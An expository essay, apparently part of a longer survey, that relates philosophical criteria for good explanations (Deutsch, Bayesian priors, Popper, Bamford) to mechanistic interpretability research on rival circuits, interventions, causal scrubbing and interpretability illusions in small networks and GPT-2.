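These become 0.91 for R and 0.09 for F when rescaled to add up to one. If the outcome had been anything else, R would have dropped to zero. F accommodates every outcome, so it gains less from any one of them. F can still end up more probable than R if it started with much better support. If it had started out ten times as probable as R, the two would now be equally probable.

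Setting F's adjustable part to 3 after the experiment doesn't improve F's standing against R, even if F then fits the outcome as well as R does. F's original probability of 0.5 covered all ten settings, so if they were equally probable, the version set to 3 started with 0.05. That version gives the outcome a probability of 1, so its product is 0.05 × 1, the same as F's product before the adjustment. This is one reason to prefer Einstein's account of Mercury's orbit to Hall's adjusted exponent.

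The same penalty can apply to someone who swaps whole mechanisms. An engineer might think of ten rigid mechanisms, one for each outcome, and adopt whichever one fits. The mechanism she ends up with looks just like R, but her claim was that one of the ten is right, which ruled out no outcome. Unless she has separate evidence for the mechanism she adopted, it deserves only a tenth of the prior probability she gave to the whole group. Anyone who sees only her final choice will give it too much credit, so applying the penalty requires knowing which other mechanisms she would have accepted.

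Deutsch rejects this calculation, because he doesn't think theories have probabilities or that a successful prediction supports them. But he would judge F similarly, since an explanation that could fit any outcome doesn't explain the one that happened.

### A formula for hard to vary

Researchers who study neural networks also have to choose between mechanisms, and two groups have published incompatible mechanisms for the same task. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) respond by collecting standards from four philosophical accounts of explanation and defining most of them mathematically. They consider the most important standards to be simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary. They also define precision, which is how much probability an explanation is expected to give to the data if the explanation is true. R has a precision of 0 bits and F has a precision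 of −3.3 bits.

Their formula for hard to vary gives an explanation E the score

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability that E assigns to the data its author used to fit it. k(E) is E's complexity, for example the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. E is hard to vary if its score is a local maximum, meaning no explanation a few edits away scores higher. An edit inserts, deletes, replaces or transposes symbols in the written explanation.

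The lamp and dials example illustrates the formula. Suppose the engineer made one error in recording the 100 settings, marking the lamp as lit for 3 and 4 when it stayed dark. Under each explanation below, each entry has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The complexities are invented, and all quantities below are in bits.

| Explanation | Log accuracy | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaft | −8.1 | 40 | −48.1 |
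| Shaft, with an exception for 3 and 4 | −1.4 | 50.6 | −52.1 |
| One switch, on the first dial only | −339.5 | 30 | −369.5 |
| Switches on both dials | −8.1 | 40 | −48.1 |

Adding the exception improves the fit by 6.6 bits. But describing the exception takes 10.6 bits, with 6.6 to pick out one setting in 100 and an assumed 4 to state that it is an exception. The patched explanation therefore scores lower, as it should, because the patch only preserves a mistake in the notebook.

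Replacing the shaft with the switches doesn't change the score, because the two mechanisms fit equally well and are equally complex. An explanation partway between them, such as one with a switch on only one dial, scores far worse. The shaft and the switches can therefore both be local maxima, and the engineer could move from one to the other and have a hard-to-vary explanation each time.

That isn't always a fault. Einstein's theory was also a long way from Newton's, and a rule against distant swaps would have excluded it. But the formula doesn't separate justified distant swaps from arbitrary ones, because it compares an explanation only with its neighbours. Suppose the engineer adds the equal delays to her data, and the shaft explanation gave them a probability of 0.01. Its score falls by 6.6 bits and the switches' score falls by almost nothing, so comparing the two directly now favours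 the switches. Yet the shaft explanation can still be a local maximum, and so count as hard to vary despite its failed prediction, if describing a motor that speeds up by the right amount takes more than 6.6 bits.

The formula also differs from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's description of the idea. They write that a patch should reduce an explanation's success on new data, after allowing for complexity. They measure that success separately, as fruitfulness, but the formula uses accuracy on data the explanation's author has already fitted. New data would be a better test. If the engineer tried 3 and 4 again, the lamp would stay dark, and the patched shaft explanation would do worse than the plain one. New timings could also distinguish the shaft from the switches.

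Ties are another difficulty. Changing a god's name in a myth needn't affect its accuracy or complexity, so the myth could be a local maximum surrounded by equally good variants. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could require an explanation to score strictly higher than its neighbours. But then a good explanation would fail whenever it could be reworded without changing its score, unless different wordings counted as the same explanation.

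In an appendix they add a measure of ad hocness, based on work by the philosopher Samuel Schindler. In words, an added hypothesis H is ad hoc if it explains the awkward data but neither the original explanation E nor the background theories B give evidence for it. The measure is

Adhoc = P(H) − P(H | E, B)

where the last term is the probability of H given E and B. This is above zero only if E and B make H less probable. If they have no bearing on H, it scores zero, even though it has no evidence and so meets the condition in words. The measure is also too kind to wild hypotheses. One that starts with a probability of 0.001 can't score more than 0.001, even if the background theories rule it out completely. One that falls from 0.3 to 0.2 scores 0.1, a hundred times as much. Dividing the two probabilities instead of subtracting them would fix this.

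### Is it just simplicity?

Without the word "local", Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula is a familiar trade-off between fit and simplicity. A Bayesian who halved an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit of complexity would rank explanations in the same order as this formula. This helps critics who argue that "hard to vary" is just another name for "simple".

Deutsch denies it, because "Demeter did it" is simple and very easy to vary. The critics can answer that the myth is short only because it leaves out what happened. A version that gave the date and severity of each winter would be about as long as the weather records. This is a good answer about myths, but it doesn't help with the shaft and the switches, which both predict the lamp correctly and are equally long.

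Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, distinguishes two possible meanings of "hard to vary". Internal variability is how much someone can change an explanation without changing its predictions. External variability is how much they have to change it to fit new data. Neither is the same as an explanation's length, so Elton concludes that being hard to vary is close to simplicity but distinct from it.

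He suggests measuring internal variability by counting the models that fit the data equally well (the Rashomon set). He knows of no easy way to do this for a large neural network, but Prinz and colleagues did something very similar by counting the simulated lobster circuits that produced the right rhythm. A large count suggests that the data can't identify the mechanism. It doesn't favour any one candidate, since each is a variant of all the others.

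Elton proposes measuring external variability by the length of the shortest program that turns the old model into one that fits the new data, and he thinks shorter is better. This makes sense for data already collected. By this measure the tilted axis does better than the Greek myth, which needed an extra sentence to fit the Australian summer. But if travellers had found something else, a different sentence would have made the myth fit that too. A good explanation should need little change to fit what people observe and a great deal to fit what they might have observed but didn't. A measure based only on the observed data can't capture the second requirement.

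### Who decides what counts as a small change?

Elton also notes that the set of permitted variants has to be limited. Otherwise, anyone could turn any explanation into any other with enough additions and deletions, and all explanations would be equally variable. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes count. The physicist and Bayesian Sean Carroll, introducing an interview with Deutsch, calls the question of what counts as the best explanation "a little bit fuzzy". The formula still requires judgement, because it depends on how someone writes the explanation down and measures its complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves regard the right measure of simplicity for neural networks as an open question.

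Deutsch accepts that scientists will sometimes disagree about whether an explanation is bad. He thinks this would be a serious problem only if the rules were supposed to give a theory authority, because two opposite conclusions can't both have it. He sees the rules as ways to find mistakes. Scientists who disagree will pursue different research, and one of them may find evidence that counts against a theory by both their standards.

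This reply is reasonable for a scientific community with plenty of time, though less useful to someone who has to act on one explanation now. But Bayesians can't avoid judgement either, since they have to choose prior probabilities, and Popper's rule requires a judgement about which consequences people can test. Stating in advance which changes would count as small at least prevents a defender from deciding this after seeing the result.

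### Was there a refutation to avoid?

In *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation* (1989), Gregory Bamford argues that Popper's account of avoiding a refutation is incoherent. To refute a claim, as Bamford uses the word, is to prove it false. If Foucault had proved that light is not a stream of particles, nothing physicists did afterwards could have avoided that refutation. If the fault lay in an auxiliary hypothesis, he had not refuted the particle theory, so there was no refutation to avoid. Bamford thinks Popper was misled partly by confusing a sentence with what it means, and a claim with someone's belief in it. After a claim is proved false, a defender can redefine a word and keep the sentence, or keep believing the claim, but neither makes the claim true.

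Bamford also examines Popper's two objections to ad hoc hypotheses. The first is that they are circular, and Bamford agrees that this is a fault. If the fossils are the only reason to believe in a land bridge, the bridge can't independently explain them. The second is that they reduce a theory's empirical content, meaning how much it rules out. Bamford doesn't consider this a fault, and the engineer's case supports him. When she gives up the shaft and claims only that the lamp lights on even sums, she claims less, but she isn't evading anything. She would be evading if she still presented that weaker claim as an explanation of how the box works.

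Bamford is right that "avoiding a refutation" is a misleading phrase, since swapping the mechanism does not save the old mechanism from refutation. Popper's rule is still useful as advice about what to do next, because a scientist who changes an assumption can usually work out what else should then be true and test it.

Bamford's own standard depends on what people knew about the assumption they blamed. Before 1846, astronomers assumed that the known planets were the only bodies affecting Uranus. They made this assumption for convenience, knowing very little about the region beyond Uranus, and had little reason to keep it once the planet strayed from its predicted path. Bamford concludes that Newton's law was not refuted even provisionally, and that looking for another planet was the rational response. By the same standard, a planet inside Mercury's orbit was a reasonable guess in 1859, but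 not after fifty years of searches had given astronomers good reason to think the region was empty.

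## How many mechanisms fit the same neural network?

The Bayesian penalty for swapping whole mechanisms depends on how many other explanations a researcher would have accepted. Nobody can count these explanations in most neural networks, but Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one network, they found more than 45,000 explanations that passed the field's usual tests.

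### Searching a tiny network

The network had learned XOR, a rule that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The engineer's lamp would follow this rule if it lit on odd sums, with 1 standing for an odd digit. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, joined by only 18 connections.

Researchers looking for a mechanism can start with where it is in the network or with what it computes. Méloux and colleagues tried both. In the first approach, they tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and running what remained as a network of its own. A circuit passed if its circuit error was zero, and 85 passed.

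They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND (1 if both inputs are 1) or OR (1 if at least one is). This means choosing a threshold and counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. A reading is consistent if translating a unit's inputs into 0s and 1s and then applying the gate gives the same value as letting the network compute the unit's activation and then translating that. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543.

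A researcher who starts with the "what" picks an algorithm, then looks for units that hold its intermediate values. The test is the interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input while giving some units the activations they have on another. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 such runs. A mapping is perfect if the network and the algorithm give the same output in all 16, for every intermediate value. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network and found perfect mappings for both, 159 in total, leaving out any that a wider mapping already covered.

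The fuller lists published for another XOR network help explain the large numbers. That network has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 readings in total, and the lists give all 24 readings of one circuit. One unit in that circuit is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. The unit computes "not both" if the threshold for counting it as active is low, and "neither" if the threshold is high. Twelve readings use each threshold. A researcher who allowed the unit three values, one for each level of activity, could say that it counts the 1s and wouldn't have to choose a threshold.

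Other readings differ only on inputs that never occur. The next layer receives the values of "not both" and "neither" from the units before it. If "not both" is false, "neither" must also be false, so two gates that differ only when "not both" is false and "neither" is true fit the network equally well.

### Different explanations or different wordings?

Méloux and colleagues count a change of algorithm or location as a new explanation. They tried to exclude trivial duplicates, such as readings that differ only in which value is called 0 and which is called 1, but some may remain. Their search also missed some candidates because it didn't consider values that several units hold jointly. The totals could therefore be too high or too low.

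The two strategies also give very different totals. For the network with 59 circuits, only four of the 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain length passed the interchange test, with twelve mappings in total. A larger set of networks had about ten perfect mappings per network on average, compared with 107,000 consistent readings. Most of the explanations in the headline figure have therefore passed only the weaker test, which involves no interventions inside the network.

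Even the twelve mappings contain duplicates. One formula computes "at least one" and "not both" and requires each to be true. Another computes "neither" and "both" and requires each to be false. The two formulas use the same units for these values, with 0 and 1 swapped. The other two formulas are related in the same way. If a step and its negation count as the same step, the twelve mappings become six. Two of these place the short formula in different units, and the other four belong to a longer formula that computes XOR and then checks again that at least one input is 1.

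*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a general rule for such cases: two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Any network with a unit for "at least one" also has a unit for "neither", since it is the same unit with its values reversed, so the rule treats those formulas as equivalent. It treats the shaft and the switches as different explanations, because a box can contain either without the other.

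The rule gives sensible answers only at a fixed level of detail. "Check whether each digit is odd, then compare" describes both a box with two switches and a box with a clerk inside. By the rule, this description isn't equivalent to "two switches", even though the two are compatible and "two switches" is just more detailed. Sun and Toneva therefore make equivalence depend on a chosen level of detail. The same issue came up with the simulated lobster circuits.

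Nobody can list every network that implements an explanation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by comparing networks. They make altered copies of two networks by changing components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. They then check whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own copy than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if the copy is always closer and 1 if it is closer only half the time, which means the networks are indistinguishable.

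To calibrate the score, they wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are the numbers 1 to 10 in some order. Four of the programs sort the numbers, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks from each program, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Pairs of networks made from the same program scored high. Pairs made from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. So the score can distinguish methods even when networks give nearly the same answers, and it reflects that two kinds of sorting are more alike than sorting and counting.

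This method can't determine which of several explanations of one network is correct, because it compares networks without describing what either does. The researcher also has to start with a circuit, so that she knows which components she may alter. If the network has several circuits for the task, changes outside one of them may damage another.

### What narrows the field?

The XOR results come from toy networks, which may mislead. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why it would. Their own results are mixed. When they increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which they found no valid explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent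 of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

But when they trained a network of fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations for each gate fell. It kept falling up to four gates, after which they found no significant change. A plausible reason is that a network with more tasks has fewer units to spare for each one. Language models are much larger than these networks but also do far more, so the toy results don't settle whether language models should have more or fewer explanations per task.

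Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It has about 117,000 connections, too many to search, but they had designed it to end in a few layers of three units or fewer. They searched only these last layers, which have 21 connections, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209. The argument is valid, but the circuits it counts are only shown to differ in the last layers, a part about as small as the XOR network. It shows that adding a large network in front doesn't remove the problem, but not that large networks have the problem throughout.

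Preferring sparse networks or circuits, meaning those with few active parts, might also rule out some explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that this didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different one. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) reports that, in similar small networks, training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly correlated with having a unique circuit. Larger hidden layers again produced more equivalent circuits. Simpler tasks left the networks with a single causal pathway but more redundant circuits. If many circuits can share one pathway, the number of circuits overstates the number of mechanisms.

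### Two circuits in a language model

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The main task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The model is right if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections between its components, which are mainly attention heads (parts that move information between words) and blocks of ordinary units. Chen and colleagues looked for circuits that could do the task with all other connections set to zero, which they call sheaves.

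Chen and colleagues searched for a circuit by adjusting which connections to keep. The search penalised wrong answers, large circuits, and circuits whose removal left the model able to do the task. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a further penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both got every example right. They share 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 that appear in either. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance. The overlap is small, but it is about twice the 46 or so connections that two random sets of those sizes would share. In eight other language tests, they found pairs that overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent.

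Next they ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged about 930 connections, and only 11 connections appeared in all 20. They conclude that the searches aren't converging on a common core, but their results can support the opposite conclusion. Twenty random sets of that size would almost certainly share no connections, and these 11 alone get more than 90 per cent of the examples right. They look like a core, surrounded by hundreds of less important connections that differ from one search to the next.

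Chen and colleagues reduced the core to a chain of three connections running from the input through the first block of ordinary units and one late attention head to the output. This chain alone gets 86.7 per cent of the examples right. When they prohibited these three connections, the search could not find a circuit that did the whole task well. It succeeded only after they separated the sentences by the order of the two names and treated each order as its own task. They take this as evidence that the chain isn't essential. The result could equally mean that whether a task has a core depends on how broadly someone defines the effect.

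They also deleted the three connections from the full model:

| Connections deleted | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Breaking one link in this chain does almost no damage. If GPT-2 relied on the chain alone, breaking one link would do as much damage as breaking all three. The chain can do most of the task by itself, but it doesn't describe how the full model does it.

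The two large circuits have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues say that such circuits are all active when the model runs normally, unlike back-up parts that switch on after damage. But when they deleted either circuit, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, even though more than nine-tenths of the other circuit was still in place. GPT-2 could not do the task with what remained, either because the 96 shared connections are vital or because the rest of the network interferes with the surviving circuit. Each circuit is sufficient when everything else is off, but that does not make it a complete mechanism in the working model.

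Some of the variety also comes from a lenient standard of success. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word. The smallest overlap between two circuits was 6 per cent under the first standard and 34 per cent under the second. Requiring circuits to reproduce more of the model's behaviour excluded many of the rivals, as extra gates had done in the toy networks.

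Chen and colleagues also prove that circuits with little overlap exist, under three main assumptions. These are that each connection adds its own contribution to the output, that the contributions combine approximately linearly on the task, and that the model's answer leads the alternatives by a wide enough margin that small changes don't alter it. Connections can be combined in so many ways that some very different combinations must add up to nearly the same total. The proof leaves out a rescaling step that real language models use, and a set of connections with the right total may not be something a researcher would call a mechanism. Chen and colleagues still regard the circuits researchers find as meaningful, but as one realisation among many.

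A coarser description may be more stable. Sun and Toneva used the same task to compare GPT-2 models with Pythia models, a family of open language models of various sizes. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If the choice of connections were entirely arbitrary, we would have little reason to expect such a clear division.

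### Explaining a stand-in for the model

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a separate network to imitate part of the model using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then use these features to explain the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) ask how trustworthy such explanations are.

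Despite the title, they don't prove that mechanistic interpretability must fail, or that a model has more than one mechanism. Their proposition is about an algorithm that checks one stand-in against one layer. Let h be the activations entering the layer, M(h) the layer's output and R(h) the stand-in's output. The proposition assumes that h lies in a box, meaning that each activation can vary independently within a fixed distance of its starting value. If the algorithm confirms a bound δ, then

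|M(h)ⱼ − R(h)ⱼ| ≤ δ

for every h in the box and every output j. This covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. The converse doesn't hold, because the algorithm may fail to confirm a bound that is in fact true. The guarantee also applies to one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built their boxes around the activations that sample sentences produced at each layer, and the boxes are still too small to link the layers into a guarantee for the whole model.

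Even a very small δ would not make an explanation unique. If two stand-ins are both within δ of the layer, they are within 2δ of each other, but they can produce those similar outputs from different features.

The features also change when the wording does. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. The average overlap (the share of features in either list that appear in both) ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model and the stand-in. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, the average overlap ranged from 0.13 to 0.54. Someone who explained the model by its top features would often give a different explanation for a sentence with the same meaning.

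Some changes in the features may accurately reflect changes in the model, since GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word after 21 per cent of the single-word changes. Retraining one of GPT-2's stand-ins reduced the certified gap by about 90 per cent, yet Ladner and Althoff could guarantee a continued place on the list for only two or three of the top 20 features. A stand-in can therefore match the model's numbers closely without giving a stable account of them.

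### Does anyone need a single explanation?

Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same results, so physicists can use either to calculate an orbit.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter which circuit the model "really" uses. Someone who wants to stop GPT-2 from completing the John and Mary sentences can delete either of Chen and colleagues' large circuits, because accuracy falls below 50 per cent in both cases.

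But unlike the two formulations of mechanics, rival circuits usually predict different results for some experiments. Someone who accepted the three-connection chain as the explanation would expect deleting one link to disable the task, but it wouldn't. The Navy's acidity theory of scurvy was also good enough for prediction and control as long as ships carried lemons. So the pragmatic reply works only if the rivals predict the same results for everything the user plans to do. If she plans to change the network, they have to match on the results of interventions as well as on its ordinary answers. Méloux and colleagues recommend stating such goals explicitly, which would at least let other researchers see which disagreements matter.

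## Can interventions inside a network rule out rival mechanisms?

Two circuits that give the same answers may give different ones when a researcher directly changes an activation. She can use the difference to choose between them, as long as each circuit implies a definite result for the change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on the statistics of mechanistic explanations, contains an example small enough to check by hand.

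### Two pathways to one answer

The example network has one input, X, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X. The four candidate circuits contain neither unit, A alone, B alone, or both.

The weakest test compares outputs. The researcher sets the units outside each candidate to 0 and measures the candidate's circuit error. The candidate with neither unit always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1, so its error is p. The other three candidates make no errors, because either copy of the input is enough to produce the right output.

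She might then prefer the smallest circuit. That leaves A alone tied with B alone, and no preference that treats the two units alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Preferring the smallest circuit also excludes the candidate with both units, which is the correct one.

Ablation gives her more evidence. She sets A to 0 and leaves the rest of the network running. The output doesn't change, because B still carries the input, and the same happens when she ablates B instead. If A alone were the mechanism, ablating it would have made the output 0 every time, so she can rule out A alone. Ablating B rules out B alone in the same way. But if she asks only whether each unit matters, she will conclude that neither does.

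In activation patching, she replaces a unit's activation with the one it had on another input. On X = 1, A's activation is 1. When she gives A that value in a run on X = 0, the output changes from 0 to 1, which could not happen if B alone were the mechanism. The table gives the outputs of the network and each remaining candidate after every change she can make to one unit.

| Change | Network | A alone | B alone | Both |
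|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| A set to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| B set to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| B set to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every row. She could have found this by changing only A, because setting A to 0 rules out the circuit with just A, and setting it to 1 rules out the circuit with just B.

Patching makes the same replacement as an interchange intervention, and many researchers use the two names for the same thing. But someone who patches may check only whether the output changes, while an interchange intervention tests whether it changes as a particular algorithm predicts. It can therefore exclude a wrong algorithm as well as a wrong location. In ordinary runs A and B are always equal, so the rules "1 if either is 1" and "1 if both are 1" give the same output. When A is set to 1 and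 B is left at 0, the first rule gives 1 and the second gives 0. The network gives 1, which excludes the second rule.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree. If they agree on every intervention the researcher allows, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to changes as the network does.

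As long as at least one candidate mechanism fits perfectly, adding interventions can only shorten the list of perfect fits. But in this example everyone knew where the two pathways were. In a large network, which pathways can substitute for each other may depend on the input, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the interventions that separate them as an open problem.

### Changes that should make no difference

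A good explanation of a network also implies that many changes should have no effect. Causal scrubbing, a method that the AI safety group Redwood Research published in 2022, tests these implications. The researcher replaces each activation with one from a randomly chosen input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation treats a component as irrelevant, the replacement can come from any input. She makes the replacements throughout the network at once and measures how much of the network's accuracy remains.

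One claim about the network in the box is that unit *c* holds whether the first digit is odd. Under this claim, a researcher can replace *c*'s activation on 3 and 4 with its activation on 7 and 1, since 3 and 7 are both odd, and the lamp should stay dark. If *c* instead holds the total, the replacement changes that total from 7 to 8 and the lamp lights. In that case, because the second digit of the other input is random, about half of such replacements would produce a wrong answer, and the claim would fail.

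Scrubbing is much less likely to reject a claim that says a component holds more information than it does. Suppose she claims that *c* holds both digits exactly. The only input equivalent to 3 and 4 is then 3 and 4, so the replacement changes nothing and the claim passes whatever *c* holds. An interchange intervention would reveal this mistake. If *c* held both digits and the rest of the network read them from there, putting its activation from 7 and 1 into a run on 3 and 4 would light the lamp. If *c* holds only whether the first digit is odd, the swap changes nothing, because 3 and 7 are both odd. The two methods rule out different errors, so a careful researcher would use both.

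### Testing the rest of the network

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post in a 2026 series on the online forum LessWrong, describes several interventions on a small network that has learned XOR. The researchers had found several circuits that gave the right answer on all four inputs. Tests with noisy inputs and inputs far outside the normal range had not shown which of the two leading candidates, circuits 34 and 44, was better.

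For the new tests, they run the network on two inputs, one "clean" and one "corrupted". They treat the circuit as one block and everything else in the network as its environment, then move either the circuit or the environment between the two runs.

| Test | What they move | The circuit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The clean circuit into the corrupted run | the clean answer comes back |
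| Necessity | The corrupted circuit into the clean run | the clean answer disappears |
| Completeness | The clean environment into the corrupted run | the clean answer does not come back |
| Independence | The corrupted environment into the clean run | the clean answer survives |

Several circuits scored perfectly on sufficiency, and several did on necessity. Only circuit 34 had the top score for completeness, and it also had the top score for independence. So only the tests that changed the environment separated the candidates. The two-pathway network shows why this can help. When the clean input is 1, A alone is sufficient, but it isn't complete, because B can restore the answer without A.

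It is odd that the sufficiency and independence scores differ. Moving the clean circuit into the corrupted run and moving the corrupted environment into the clean run both seem to produce a clean circuit in a corrupted environment, so the two scores should be equal. They presumably differ because the researchers hold the part they move at fixed values while the network recomputes the other part. If so, the choice of circuit 34 depends partly on which part they held fixed. It would be worth repeating the test on more than one tiny network before relying on it.

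The tests also gave the same score to several versions of Circuit 34 that contain the same units but connect them differently. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* suggests that methods based on activations may have reached their limit here, and proposes studying the network's weights instead. That may be premature, because the four tests change the activations of whole units and so are poorly suited to separating circuits that contain the same units. Researchers can also patch the path between two components, or delete one connection at a time, as Chen and colleagues did with their chain in GPT-2.

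### Switching on a dormant pathway

Setting A to 1 while B stays at 0 puts the network into a state it never reaches by itself. This is why the intervention can distinguish between candidate mechanisms that ordinary inputs can't. It also means a researcher may be observing something the network could do but normally doesn't.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when someone patches a single direction in the activations and leaves the rest alone. Let **h** be the activations on the current input and **v** a direction of length 1. Let p be how far **h** extends along **v**, and p′ the same quantity on the other input. The patched activations are

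**h** + (p′ − p)**v**

Their example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input x unchanged:

**h** = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also copies the input, but its weight is 0, so it is disconnected and cannot affect the output. The second unit could affect the output, but its activation is always 0, so it is dormant.

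Suppose a researcher patches from a run on 7 into a run on 3, along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The current activations are (3, 0, 3), and p′ − p is 4/√2, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two units. The activations become (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. Patching the third unit would give the same output, but this patch leaves that unit unchanged. The difference between the two inputs comes from the first unit, which is disconnected, and reaches the output through the second, which is dormant without the patch.

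Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2, using the task in which the model completes a sentence about John and Mary. Earlier work had found attention heads that signal where the repeated name first appeared, and later heads that use this signal to choose the other name. A block of ordinary units between them, in layer 8, seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found a direction in this block that appeared to hold the position signal. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output.

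For comparison, they also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced GPT-2's preference for the right name, measured on a logarithmic scale. A reduction of 100 per cent removes the preference, and a larger one makes GPT-2 prefer the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Block of units | Residual stream |
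|---|---|---|
| The direction the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

GPT-2 typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1. A 46.7 per cent reduction in the log-odds would lower this to roughly 6 to 1. That is a large effect for one direction in one block, even though the patch changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time.

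But most of the effect came from a part of the direction that should have done nothing. The block has 3,072 units and passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions don't affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, the effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. Patching the whole block made GPT-2 slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, by contrast, the three corresponding patches all had about the same effect.

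Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on names, objects and sentence patterns not used in the search, so the direction in the block wasn't just a record of particular names. But they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. The search could therefore find a "position feature" in a block that had learned nothing about names.

They found similar directions for facts. One kind of patch could make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part. They also showed that a common way of editing facts, which makes a small change to one block's weights, is approximately equivalent to changing the activations along one direction. This could explain why researchers can edit a fact at a place where their tests had not located it.

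Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it would include some intuitive and desirable explanations. The test can therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept, they argue. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Geiger led the work that introduced distributed alignment search, and he also co-authored the conference version of the paper he was replying to.

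The three-unit network shows why the objection about the definition has some force. Makelov and colleagues note in a footnote that the same hidden layer can be described with rotated axes, so that the "illusory" direction carries the input and the other two axes become a disconnected and dormant pair. Nothing in that network makes one description the true one. They answer that in GPT-2 a similar redescription would have to mix activations from separate components. The block might also contain two signals about position that normally cancel, in which case the patch would have separated two real signals. They find this implausible because their results suggest that nearly every block between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

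A researcher who reported only the 46.7 per cent in the table would have claimed that the block holds the position signal. The other two rows count against that claim, and she can measure them without settling what counts as an illusion.

### When the alignment map does the work

Distributed alignment search uses a simple kind of alignment map, in which one or a few directions represent a variable in the algorithm. A more complex map can turn all of a layer's activations into a new set of numbers. The researcher replaces some of those numbers with values from another run, then reverses the map to turn the result back into activations.

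Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if there is no limit on how complex the map can be. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a perfect causal abstraction of any network, at least for interventions that use values taken from other runs. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning someone could number them one by one, as with pieces of text.
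- Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, there are some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

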